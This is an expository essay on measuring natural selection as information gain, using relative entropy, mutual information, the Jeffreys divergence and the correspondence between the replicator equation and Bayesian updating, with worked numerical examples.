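# Natural selection and Bayesian updating as information gain

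## Fitness, frequencies and relative entropy

Natural selection makes variants that leave more offspring more common in a population over generations. Since the middle of the twentieth century, biologists have asked whether this change can be measured in bits, the unit engineers use for messages and computer memory. It can be, using relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, which revises the probabilities of hypotheses given evidence. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives natural selection, Bayesian updating and the common methods for training neural networks from a single equation for change.

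A population can be said to acquire information, or even to learn about its surroundings, in the sense that the frequencies of its variants come to depend on the conditions in which it has lived. This does not imply that the population has beliefs. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, use the example of a cactus. Selection has made plants like cacti more likely to be found on dry ground, so a cactus is evidence that the local ground is dry. A visitor who knew nothing about the climate could therefore examine the plants and make a better guess about it. *What is Life?* (2026) describes the mechanism as a continual test of competing variants, in which the variants that reproduce more successfully become more probable. Measuring the information in bits requires a rule for how frequencies change and a measure of how large a change is.

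### The update rule

Sort the population into types. A type is any one of the competing variants, such as a strain of bacteria or a version of a gene. The frequency of type i, written q_i, is its share of the population, and the frequencies of all types add up to 1. The fitness of type i, written w_i, is the number of offspring that an individual of that type leaves on average. In the simplest case the offspring are exact copies of the parent. The mean fitness of the population weights each type's fitness by its frequency:

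mean w = q_1 w_1 + q_2 w_2 + … + q_n w_n

After one round of reproduction, type i makes up the share

q'_i = q_i w_i / (mean w)

of the new generation. The top of the fraction is the number of offspring that type i contributes, per member of the old population, and the bottom is the number that all types contribute together. Population geneticists know this as the haploid model of selection. Game theorists and economists call it the replicator equation.

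For example, suppose four types each have frequency 1/4, and their fitnesses are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The mean fitness is (4 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2. If there are 100 individuals of each type at the start, the next generation has 400, 200, 100 and 100, or 800 in all.

| Type | Old frequency | Fitness | Relative fitness | New frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
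| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The fourth column gives relative fitness, a type's fitness divided by the mean fitness. It is the factor by which the type's share grows or shrinks, and its average over the old population is always 1. Type 2 doubles in number but keeps the same share, because the whole population also doubles. Types 3 and 4 only maintain their numbers, so they lose half their share. The new frequencies depend only on the ratios between fitnesses. Fitnesses of 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/2 would give the same new frequencies, though the population would not grow. The rule also cannot introduce a missing type, since a frequency of zero stays at zero whatever the fitness.

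The rule covers only selection. In a real population of 400, chance would push the counts away from 400, 200, 100 and 100, and mutation would turn some offspring into other types. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) makes this a main objection to treating evolution as a form of learning, because the match with Bayes' rule holds only without mutation and in an infinite population. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, deals with mutation by reading q'_i as the fraction of the new generation that descends from type i, whatever type its members now are. Suppose a tenth of type 1's offspring mutate into type 2. Type 1 then makes up 45 per cent of the new generation and type 2 makes up 30 per cent, but q'_1 is still 1/2 because half of the new generation descends from type 1. This reading separates selection from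 everything else that happens between parent and offspring, so a measure built on q' describes selection alone, and mutation may undo part of what it measures.

### Entropy as the length of a message

The measure comes from coding theory. Suppose a field worker draws individuals from the population at random and radios the type of each one to a colleague, using only the digits 0 and 1. In the old population the four types are equally common, and the most efficient code gives each a two-digit word: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Each report therefore takes two bits.

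In the new population half of the reports concern type 1, so it pays to give type 1 a short word. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 does this. The colleague can read it without any gaps between words, because no word in it is the beginning of another. The average cost per report is now

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

The words in this code have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, which are the base-2 logarithms of 2, 4, 8 and 8. In general the ideal word for a type of frequency q_i is log2(1/q_i) digits long. A type with a frequency of 1/32 gets five digits, and one with a frequency of 1/2 gets a single digit. The average of these ideal lengths is the entropy of the distribution:

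H(q) = sum over all types of q_i log2(1/q_i)

No code that lets the colleague recover every report can use fewer bits on average. When the frequencies are not powers of 1/2, the field worker can bring the average number of bits per report as close to the entropy as desired by coding long runs of reports together. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when the whole population is of one type, since there is then nothing to report, and with n types its maximum is log2(n), reached when all are equally common. In the example it falls from 2 bits to 1.75 bits.

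### Relative entropy: the cost of the wrong frequencies

Suppose the field worker does not know that selection has taken place and keeps using the two-digit code for the new population. Each report then uses 2 bits, when an average of 1.75 would be enough. The excess of 0.25 bits per individual is the relative entropy of the new frequencies with respect to the old ones.

For any two distributions p and q over the same types, the relative entropy is

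D(p||q) = sum over all types of p_i log2(p_i / q_i)

It is the average number of extra digits per report when the true frequencies are p and the code is the ideal one for q. Each term compares the word length that q prescribes, log2(1/q_i), with the length that p prescribes, log2(1/p_i), and weights the difference by how often the type really turns up. For a population under selection, p is the new distribution q' and q is the old one. The ratio q'_i/q_i is then the relative fitness of type i, and the sum for the four types is

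D(q'||q) = 1/2 × log2(2) + 1/4 × log2(1) + 1/8 × log2(1/2) + 1/8 × log2(1/2)
= 0.5 + 0 − 0.125 − 0.125
= 0.25 bits.

D(q'||q) is the information gain of the round of selection. It equals the drop in entropy, 2 − 1.75, only because the example starts with all types equally common. From any other starting point the two can differ widely. If the four types start at 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, with fitnesses 16, 8, 2 and 1, the mean fitness is 4 and the new frequencies are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits both before and after, because the frequencies are the same four numbers in a different order, but the information gain is 0.875 bits. When a rare and favourable type spreads from one per cent of a population to fifty, entropy goes up. Relative entropy is therefore a better measure than the change in entropy of how far selection has moved a population.

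Relative entropy is also the average weight of evidence in one observation. Suppose an observer draws individuals without knowing whether they come from the old population or the new one. Each draw of type i favours the new population by a factor of q'_i/q_i, and the logarithms of these factors add up from draw to draw. If the draws come from the new population, the average logarithm per draw is D(q'||q). At 0.25 bits per draw, forty draws supply about 10 bits, enough to turn even odds into odds of roughly a thousand to one.

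Relative entropy is never negative, although single terms in the sum can be, as the terms for types 3 and 4 are. This follows from coding, because a code built for the wrong frequencies cannot have a shorter average length than the code built for the right ones. It can also be proved from the fact that the natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q_i/p_i, multiplying by p_i and summing over the types that occur in p turns the left side into −D(p||q), up to the constant that converts natural logarithms to base 2. The right side becomes the sum of the q_i minus the sum of the p_i, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. Hence D(p||q) is at least zero, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. A round of selection therefore has zero information gain only if all the types present are equally fit.

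Relative entropy is also not symmetric, so mathematicians do not count it as a true distance. The four-type example hides this by coincidence. Using the new code 0, 10, 110, 111 on the old population would take an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits where 2 would do, which again wastes 0.25 bits. The asymmetry appears with two types that each have frequency 1/2 and have fitnesses of 9 and 1, so that selection moves their frequencies to 0.9 and 0.1. Coding the new population with the old frequencies wastes 0.53 bits per individual, while coding the old population with the new frequencies wastes 0.74. These amounts differ because each average runs over a different population. The second type has a long word in the new code, about 3.3 digits, and makes up half of the old population.

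If one type has a fitness of zero, it dies out. A code built for the survivors has no codeword for it, so the relative entropy of the old population from the new one, D(q||q'), is infinite. The information gain D(q'||q) cannot become infinite in this way, because selection never produces a type that was absent before.

### Mutual information

The figure of 0.25 bits depends only on the frequencies, so it would be the same for four strains of bacteria in a dose of antibiotic as for four kinds of moth in a wood. The environment enters the calculation only through the fitnesses. The cactus example needs a measure that includes the environment as a separate variable. That measure is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another.

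The four-type example can be extended to two kinds of place, dry and wet, that are equally common. All four types start at 1/4 in both. Their fitnesses are 4, 2, 1 and 1 in dry places, as before, and 1, 1, 2 and 4 in wet places. After one round the frequencies are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 in dry places and the reverse in wet ones. If a field worker doesn't know which kind of place an individual came from, the relevant frequencies are the pooled ones, 5/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 5/16, whose entropy is about 1.95 bits. A field worker who knows the place can switch between two codes and use an average of 1.75 bits per report in each. Knowing the place therefore saves about 0.20 bits per report, which is the mutual information between type and place.

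The saving is the same in the other direction. Before seeing any organism, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether a place is dry or wet. Seeing an individual of type 1 makes dry four times as likely as wet, and seeing one of type 2 makes it twice as likely. Averaged over all the individuals the observer might see, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.80 bits, so the saving is again 0.20 bits. These figures quantify the two-way relation between cactus and climate. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (Carvajal-Rodríguez, 2024) explains that mutual information is also the relative entropy of the actual joint frequencies of type and place from the frequencies that would hold if the two were unrelated.

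The mutual information, 0.20, is a little less than the information gain of 0.25 in each place. The difference is the part of the change that dry and wet places have in common. In both, selection favours the outer types, 1 and 4, as a group over the middle ones, and that shift doesn't help identify which kind of place an organism comes from.

### Origins

Engineers found part of this before biologists did. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed that a gambler who receives advance results over an unreliable wire can make money grow at a rate equal to the rate at which the wire transmits information. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that an organism's genetic constitution would arise by chance.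 He tied the rate at which it accumulates to the fitness that a population gives up in replacing one gene by another. Karev (2009), in *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information*, measured the information that selection produces by the relative entropy between a population's initial and current distributions. Frank (2012) connected these quantities to the standard equations of population genetics by showing that the rise in mean log fitness due to selection is the sum of the relative entropies in both directions. He regards information as the primary quantity and the variance in fitness, on which evolutionary theory had long relied, as merely its algebraic equivalent.

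## How many bits one round of selection adds

The 0.25 bits of information gain in the four-type example came from comparing the frequencies before and after selection. The same number can be calculated from log fitness, the logarithm of a type's fitness, and this calculation also shows how the bits relate to the rise in fitness that selection causes. In base 2, log fitness is the number of doublings. Types 1 and 2, with fitnesses of 4 and 2, have log fitnesses of 2 and 1, and types 3 and 4, which only replace themselves, have log fitnesses of 0. Logarithms are useful here because fitnesses multiply across generations, so their logarithms add. A type that doubles in one generation and quadruples in the next has multiplied by 8, and its log fitnesses of 1 and 2 add up to 3.

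### Two averages of log fitness

Dividing the update rule by q_i gives q'_i/q_i = w_i/(mean w). After taking logarithms and rearranging, this becomes

log2(w_i) = log2(mean w) + log2(q'_i/q_i)

The logarithm of the mean fitness is the same for every type. The last term is positive for types that gain share and negative for types that lose it. The equation is 2 = 1 + 1 for type 1 and 0 = 1 − 1 for type 3.

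The next step is to average this equation over the population, which one can do with either the new frequencies or the old ones. Write E_q'[log w] for the average log fitness under the new frequencies. The last term then averages to the information gain:

E_q'[log w] = log2(mean w) + D(q'||q)

Under the old frequencies the last term averages to the sum of q_i log2(q'_i/q_i). This is −D(q||q'), because turning a ratio upside down reverses the sign of its logarithm:

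E_q[log w] = log2(mean w) − D(q||q')

Solving both equations for the logarithm of mean fitness gives

log2(mean w) = E_q'[log w] − D(q'||q) = E_q[log w] + D(q||q')

In the example, the average log fitness is (2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75 before selection and 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25 after. The mean fitness is 2, so its logarithm is 1. Both identities hold, since 1.25 − 0.25 = 1 and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.

A parent picked at random achieves 0.75 doublings on average. An offspring picked at random has a parent that achieved 1.25 on average, because larger families supply more of the offspring. The population doubles once. Relative entropy is never negative, so the population's figure is never below the average for parents or above the average for the parents of offspring.

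Karev proved the identity for D(q'||q) in continuous time and over a period of any length. The relative entropy of the current distribution from the initial one equals the average log fitness accumulated by the lineages of the present members, minus the log of the population's growth factor. For example, if the four types go through two rounds with the same fitnesses, their accumulated log fitnesses are 4, 2, 0 and 0, and their frequencies become 8/11, 2/11, 1/22 and 1/22. The average accumulated log fitness is 3.27, and the population has grown 5.5-fold, or 2.46 doublings. The information gain since the start is 3.27 − 2.46 = 0.81 bits.

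Unlike log fitness, information gain does not add up across generations. The two rounds gain 0.25 and 0.18 bits separately, a total of 0.43. The rest of the 0.81 bits arises because the second round makes type 1 even more common, which gives type 1's first-round advantage more weight in the average.

### The rise in mean log fitness

Subtracting the old average from the new one removes the logarithm of mean fitness and leaves

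E_q'[log w] − E_q[log w] = D(q'||q) + D(q||q') = J

The sum of the two relative entropies is the Jeffreys divergence, J, so selection raises mean log fitness by exactly J, as Frank (2012) showed. In the example, mean log fitness rises from 0.75 to 1.25 bits, and the increase of 0.5 bits is the sum of the two relative entropies, 0.25 + 0.25. For the two types with fitnesses of 9 and 1, the relative entropies are 0.53 and 0.74 bits, and mean log fitness rises by their sum, 1.27 bits, from 1.58 to 2.85.

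The result assumes that each type's fitness stays fixed and only the frequencies change. Suppose a drought after the first round halves the fitness of all four types. Mean log fitness then drops from 1.25 to 0.25, below its starting value, although selection still contributed its 0.5 bits. Frank puts the effect of such changes in a separate term and gives the sex ratio as a case where this term cancels the selection term. Selection may favour parents who produce more daughters, but the advantage of producing daughters shrinks as they become common. At equilibrium this loss exactly offsets J.

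### Fisher's theorem and the variance in fitness

Population geneticists have usually measured selection by the variance in fitness. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. The geneticist George Price later found a formula that connects this variance with J. Let z_i be any trait of type i that offspring inherit unchanged. Selection changes the average of the trait by

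sum of (q'_i − q_i) z_i = sum of q_i (w_i/(mean w) − 1) z_i

Relative fitness has an average of 1, so the sum on the right is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. If the trait is relative fitness itself, the covariance is the variance in relative fitness. If the trait is log fitness, the covariance is J. In the example, relative fitness deviates from 1 by 1, 0, −1/2 and −1/2, so its variance is (1 + 0 + 1/4 + 1/4)/4 = 0.375. Multiplying these deviations by the log fitnesses 2, 1, 0 and 0 and averaging gives J = 2/4 = 0.5, as before.

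When selection is weak, both measures are approximately proportional to the variance in relative fitness. Let s_i be the relative fitness of type i minus 1. The s_i average to zero, so their variance is the average of s_i². For small s_i, ln(1 + s_i) is close to s_i, so J is close to this variance. The information gain D(q'||q) is the average of (1 + s_i) ln(1 + s_i), which is close to the average of s_i + s_i²/2, or about half the variance. Both results are in natural units, and dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts them to bits.

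| Types at the start | Fitnesses | Variance in relative fitness | Variance ÷ ln 2 | J (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 1/4 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two at 1/2 | 4.16, 1 | 0.375 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Two at 1/2 | 9, 1 | 0.640 | 0.92 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| Four at 1/4 | 1.02, 1, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.00015 | 0.000216 | 0.000215 | 0.000108 |

The approximation can be too high or too low. Its error is about half a per cent when fitnesses differ by a few per cent. With a fourfold difference, the error is 8 per cent in the four-type example and 14 per cent for the two types in the second row.

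In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) explains that many readers took Fisher's theorem to mean that a population's mean fitness rises at a rate equal to its variance in fitness, which is true only under very restrictive conditions. Price, and later Ewens and Edwards, argued that Fisher meant only the part of the change that comes from shifting frequencies while each type's fitness stays the same. Ewens concluded that the theorem, read this way, lacks the biological importance Fisher claimed for it. Baez proves that the variance equals the square of the speed at which the frequencies change, under a suitable measure of distance between distributions. Variance in fitness therefore guarantees that a population changes, but not that its mean fitness rises.

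Fisher's theorem also concerns only the genetic part of the variance in fitness, since offspring do not inherit differences due to luck or nutrition. *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information* (Frank, 2009) treats the total variance as the information available in one round of reproduction. Genes capture the genetic part, and the rest is lost. Breeders call the ratio of captured to total variance heritability.

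### Why J appears, and what each measure counts

Information theory mostly uses D. For instance, a statistician who updates a prior distribution on new data measures the gain by D(q'||q) alone. J appears in Frank's result because the rise in mean log fitness is the difference between two averages, one over the new population and one over the old. The new average exceeds the logarithm of mean fitness by D(q'||q), and the old average falls short of it by D(q||q'). J is also symmetric, so a population that moved from the new frequencies back to the old ones would have the same J.

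Frank (2012) calls J "the only correct divergence measure for models of selection". That is true if the aim is to measure the rise in mean log fitness, but the same argument applied to plain fitness gives the variance, which in this setting is the chi-square divergence. Frank prefers logarithms because selection depends only on ratios of fitness, and a logarithmic scale suits ratios. However, J is infinite whenever a type leaves no offspring, which is very common. If one of four equally common types leaves no offspring and the other three do equally well, J is infinite because the first type's log fitness is minus infinity, while the information gain is log2(4/3), or 0.42 bits, and the variance is 1/3. D(q'||q) is therefore the better measure of how many bits one round adds, and J is the better measure of how much mean log fitness rises, provided no type dies out.

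### Encoding, meaning and Fisher information

J, like D, depends only on frequencies and not on what the types are. Frank (2012) calls this the encoding of information and contrasts it with the meaning of information, which depends on the traits that selection changes. The proposed link between them is the change in bits per unit of change in a trait.

That rate is Fisher information, which Fisher developed in the 1920s to measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter. If the frequencies depend on a parameter θ, such as average beak length, Fisher information F(θ) is the sum over all types of (dq_i/dθ)²/q_i. It is large when a small change in θ changes the frequencies a lot. For small changes in θ, J in natural units is approximately F(θ) times the square of the change. When θ is the mean of a normally distributed trait with variance v, F is 1/v. If selection lengthens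 the beaks in a flock by half a standard deviation and leaves their spread the same, J is 0.25 natural units, or 0.36 bits. For a gene variant at frequency p, F is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the same small rise gives a much larger J when the variant is rare. An increase from 50 to 51 per cent gives a J of about 0.0006 bits, and an increase from 1 to 2 per cent gives about 0.010. Fisher information relates the bits to changes in traits and gene frequencies, but not to the seeds or weather that made longer beaks an advantage.

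Because J shrinks with the square of the change, splitting the same change into smaller steps reduces the total. If the four types have fitnesses of 2, √2, 1 and 1 for two rounds, they end at the same frequencies as after one round with 4, 2, 1 and 1. Each round's J is the rise in mean log fitness, and the log fitnesses are half as large as before, so the two values of J add up to 0.25 bits instead of 0.5. With n equal steps the total is 0.5/n. Baez makes a related point about continuous time, where the first derivative of information gain is zero at any instant and only the second derivative is positive. A figure in bits per round is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the round.

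### Does the identity explain anything?

The first two rows of the table count against the strong form of Frank's 2012 claim that information is primary and the variance only its algebraic equivalent. Both populations have a variance of 0.375, but one has a J of 0.50 bits and the other 0.63. Frank's exact formula accounts for the difference by multiplying the variance by the slope of a regression of log fitness on fitness and dividing by mean fitness. But computing the slope requires the log fitnesses, and anyone who has those can calculate J directly. Price's covariance gives either the variance or J, depending on the trait chosen, and the two agree only when selection is weak. Frank concedes that nothing in the mathematics favours the information reading over the statistical one, so the case for it depends on how the equations are interpreted.

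Edwards had already pointed out in 2000 that the formula Kimura derived for continuous change in 1958 is an expression for Fisher information, but he concluded that the analogy gives little insight into selection. Frank accepts much of this in his reply. The earlier work took time as the parameter, which would make selection a source of information about time, and Frank agrees that nothing interesting follows from that. The 2012 paper instead uses traits as parameters, holds for changes of any size, and limits its claims to selection as distinct from evolution as a whole. These changes improve the mathematics, but they don't show that the information reading will teach biologists something they couldn't learn from the variance.

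A more basic objection is that the identity holds for any change in frequencies. If relative fitness is defined as the ratio of new to old frequency, the rise in mean log fitness equals J for any two lists of frequencies over the same types, including the market shares of car makers or the mix of isotopes in a rock. Baez notes that almost any system of equations for the growth of positive quantities can be written as a selection model, with each quantity's growth rate as its fitness. He finds this generality remarkable, but it also means that fitting the equation is not evidence of selection.

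J measures how far the frequencies moved, whatever the cause. Suppose four equally common types have the same expected fitness, and each of 400 offspring has a parent chosen at random. Chance alone shifts the frequencies a little, and calculating fitness from that shift gives a J of about 0.011 bits on average, though there was no selection. The weak selection in the last row of the table produces about 0.0002 bits, about a fiftieth as much.

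Frank has answered the objection differently over the years. In the 2009 paper, he accepts that Fisher information describes selection "by a simple alteration of notation", and adds that no argument can settle whether such a restatement is worthwhile. He defends it as a change in the direction of inference: the usual theory predicts the next population from the current one and a rule for selection, while the information approach estimates the rule from the two populations. The defence has merit, but the calculation with 400 offspring shows that the estimate needs a model of chance, which the identity doesn't supply. In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), Frank treats entropy and information as interpretations of an underlying geometry of change. In *The Price equation program* (2018), he goes further and allows them only as descriptions, never as causes.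 This is a considerable retreat from the view that information is the primary quantity, and it seems more defensible.

The identity is more useful when the fitnesses are measured independently of the frequencies, for example as growth rates in separate cultures, because it then limits how much information selection can add. The mean log fitness of the new population cannot exceed the log fitness of the fittest type, so one round's information gain is at most the logarithm of the largest relative fitness. If the fittest type leaves twice as many offspring as the average, as type 1 does, the limit is 1 bit, however many types there are. The four-type example gains only 0.25 bits. A population reaches the limit only if all its offspring come from types with the highest fitness, as when half the population leaves two offspring each and the other half leaves none.

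## Bayes' rule as selection with likelihood as fitness

The rule that turns old frequencies into new ones also turns the prior probabilities of hypotheses into posterior ones. Suppose there are four urns with ten balls each. Urn 1 has 8 red balls, urn 2 has 4, and urns 3 and 4 have 2 each. All the other balls are white. Someone picks an urn at random, out of an observer's sight, and draws a red ball from it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from urn i:

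P(urn i | red) = P(urn i) × P(red | urn i) / P(red)

P(urn i) is the prior, the probability of urn i before the draw, which is 1/4 for each urn. P(red | urn i) is the likelihood, the probability of drawing a red ball from urn i, which is 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for the four urns. P(red) is the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihoods weighted by the prior, which is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.4. The posterior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same as the new frequencies in the four-type example.

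| Selection | Bayes' rule | Values in the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Old frequency | Prior | 1/4 each |
| Fitness | Likelihood | 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Mean fitness | Marginal likelihood | 2 and 0.4 |
| Relative fitness | Likelihood ÷ marginal likelihood | 2, 1, 1/2, 1/2 in both |
| New frequency | Posterior | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 in both |

The fitnesses are five times the likelihoods, and dividing by the mean fitness cancels the factor of five. Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, discovered this correspondence independently. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, describes a device that works the same way, which Francis Galton built for a lecture on heredity in 1877. Beads in the top compartment represent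 the parent population. As they fall, a partition shaped like the relative fitness curve diverts some of them out of sight, and the rest form the next generation. Statisticians now use the same device to teach Bayes' theorem.

The likelihoods that a hypothesis gives to all the possible observations must add up to 1, but a type's fitnesses across environments need not. Urn 1, for example, gives red a probability of 0.8, so it must give white 0.2. A type, however, can be fitter than its rivals in every environment. Suppose type A leaves four offspring in both dry and wet years, and type B leaves two. Likelihoods of 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B in each kind of year give the right update, but B's add up to only 1/2. To make B a proper hypothesis, one has to put the other half of its probability on a third kind of year that never occurs.

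### Several draws in a row

Suppose the person draws three times, putting the ball back and mixing the urn after each draw, and gets red, red and white. The posterior after each draw is the prior for the next.

| | Urn 1 | Urn 2 | Urn 3 | Urn 4 | Marginal likelihood | Its log2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | | |
| After red | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.400 | −1.32 |
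| After red | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.550 | −0.86 |
| After white | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.327 | −1.61 |

The logarithms in the last column add up to −3.80, the logarithm of 0.072, which is the probability the observer would have given the whole sequence at the start. Log population growth adds up in the same way. A population with fitnesses of 4, 2, 1 and 1 for two generations and 1, 3, 4 and 4 in the third grows by factors of 2, 2.75 and 1.64, or 9 altogether, which is 3.17 doublings. The two totals differ only because each fitness is five times the corresponding likelihood, which adds log 5, or 2.32, in each round.

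A hypothesis gains log2(likelihood ÷ marginal likelihood) bits in each round. Urn 1 gains 1.00, 0.54 and −0.71 bits, a total of 0.83, so its probability has grown by a factor of 2^0.83, or 1.78. Shalizi points out that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used the same quantity, calculated for the most favoured type, to define the intensity of selection in 1954. Urns 3 and 4 give each colour the same probability, so they always gain the same amount and no number of draws will distinguish them.

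### The average information gain

The red ball in the first draw gave an information gain of 0.25 bits. A white ball would have had likelihoods of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 and a marginal likelihood of 0.6. The posterior would have been 1/12, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/3, with an information gain of 0.145 bits. Before the draw, the observer expects red with probability 0.4 and white with probability 0.6, so the average gain is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.145 = 0.187 bits. This equals the mutual information between the urn and the colour.

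The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this average in 1956 as a measure of what an experiment is worth, and the equality with mutual information holds for any hypotheses and any data. Write P(i) for the prior, P(d) for the marginal likelihood of data d, and P(i|d) for the posterior. The average information gain is

sum over d of P(d) × [sum over i of P(i|d) log2(P(i|d)/P(i))]
= sum over i and d of P(i,d) log2(P(i,d)/(P(i) P(d)))

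because P(d) times P(i|d) is the joint probability P(i,d). The second line is the relative entropy of the joint distribution from the one that would hold if hypothesis and data were unrelated, which is the mutual information. The figure for the urns also comes out the other way round. The colour has an entropy of 0.971 bits before anyone knows the urn and 0.784 bits, on average, afterwards, a difference of 0.187.

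Lindley's identity also shows that information gains add up on average, as mutual information, if each new draw is counted only for what it reveals beyond the earlier ones. Averaged over all possible results of two draws, the total gain is 0.33 bits, with 0.19 from the first draw and 0.14 from the second. The gains don't add up in a single run, as with the two rounds of selection in the four-type example, and the total can even be smaller than either part. Drawing a red ball and then a white one brings 0.25 bits each time, but leaves the observer only 0.025 bits from the prior, because the second draw mostly reverses the first update.

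The average has to use the observer's own probabilities for the data. If urn 1 is really on the table, red balls are more common than the observer expects, and the average gain from one draw is 0.23 bits. In biology this condition usually fails, since the rate at which environments occur has no fixed relation to mean fitness. The earlier example of dry and wet places had an information gain of 0.25 bits in each place but a mutual information of only 0.20. The general formula is

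average information gain = mutual information + D(pooled new frequencies || old frequencies)

and the second term accounts for the missing 0.05 bits. It vanishes for a Bayesian observer because the possible posteriors, weighted by the marginal likelihoods, average out to the prior. For urn 1 the average is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/12 = 1/4.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose the observer is drawing from a fifth urn, with 5 red balls and 5 white, which they have never considered. The relative entropy of the true colour frequencies from those of urn 2 is 0.03 bits per draw, compared with 0.32 for each of the other three urns. The log odds of urn 2 against each of the others therefore grow by an average of 0.29 bits per draw. After 1,000 draws they have grown by about 290 bits, and the observer is practically certain, but wrong, that the balls come from urn 2.

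Shalizi proved this kind of result for much more general cases, including data in which observations depend on earlier ones. The main assumption is that, for each hypothesis, the logarithm of the data's true probability divided by their probability under the hypothesis, averaged over the number of observations, converges to a limit called the hypothesis's relative-entropy rate. Under further conditions on the prior, the posterior density of each hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a speed equal to its own rate minus the lowest rate among the hypotheses the prior allows. The posterior probability of any group of hypotheses whose rates all exceed the lowest by some fixed margin goes to zero. Updating therefore favours the hypotheses closest to the truth, even if all of them are far from it.

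The lowest rate also limits the long-run error in the predictions. If h is that rate in natural units, the errors in the predicted probabilities of the next observation, summed over its possible outcomes, eventually total at most 2√h. With urn 2 the limit is 0.29. The observer ends up predicting red with probability 0.4 and white with 0.6, so the errors total 0.2.

The conditions on the prior limit the influence of hypotheses that are too flexible. For any sequence of draws, there is a hypothesis under which that sequence repeats forever. It fits all the data so far perfectly and almost always fails soon afterwards, but by then another such hypothesis fits the longer sequence. If the prior gives these hypotheses too much weight, they dominate the posterior one after another. Shalizi therefore requires the prior to put exponentially little weight on hypotheses whose fit takes a long time to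 settle. Whether a prior meets this requirement depends partly on the process that generates the data, so examining the prior alone is not enough to check it.

One of Shalizi's examples is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are all the models that predict the next symbol from a limited number of previous ones and give every sequence of 0s and 1s some probability. None of them is correct, because the next symbol after a long run of 1s depends on whether the run's length so far is odd or even, and a model with limited memory can't keep track of that. But models with longer memories come arbitrarily close, so the predictions converge to the correct ones even though the posterior never settles and keeps moving to longer memories. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the observer has learned the rule behind the data, since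 the posterior here never rules out the sequence 010, which can't occur.

In an appendix, Shalizi interprets the theorems in terms of evolution. Bayesian updating corresponds to selection in a fluctuating environment with no new variants, and the draws of red and white balls correspond to good and bad years. A type's average log relative fitness converges to the lowest relative-entropy rate among the types minus its own rate, so it is zero for the winners and negative for all the others. The population converges on the highest long-run fitness, losing its diversity in the process.

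That loss can make predictions much worse. Suppose the only hypotheses are urn 1 and urn 3, with 8 and 2 red balls, and the true urn again has 5. An even mixture of the two would give each colour its true probability. Updating doesn't keep the mixture even, because each draw moves the odds by a factor of four towards one urn or the other. After 100 draws the observer is typically almost certain of one urn, and a later run of draws favouring the other can reverse this. Shalizi notes that a mixture of wrong models never predicts worse than its members do on average, and does better the more their predictions differ.

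### Fitness that depends on frequencies

The likelihood of a red ball under urn 1 is 0.8 however probable the other urns are, but fitness often depends on the rest of the population. For this reason Harper calls Bayesian inference a special case of the replicator equation. In *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), Akyıldız shows that one can still write each generation as a Bayesian update, but only with a likelihood that, unlike an ordinary one, depends on the whole current distribution.

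If the observer draws red three times running, the marginal likelihood rises from 0.40 to 0.55 to 0.67, because the hypotheses that predict red gain weight. Mean fitness, however, can fall under selection. Suppose cooperators have a fitness of 1 plus twice their share of the population, and defectors have twice the cooperators' fitness. Selection favours the defectors in every generation, so cooperators fall from half the population to a third and then a fifth. Mean fitness falls from 3 to 2.78 to 2.52, and the population grows more and more slowly.

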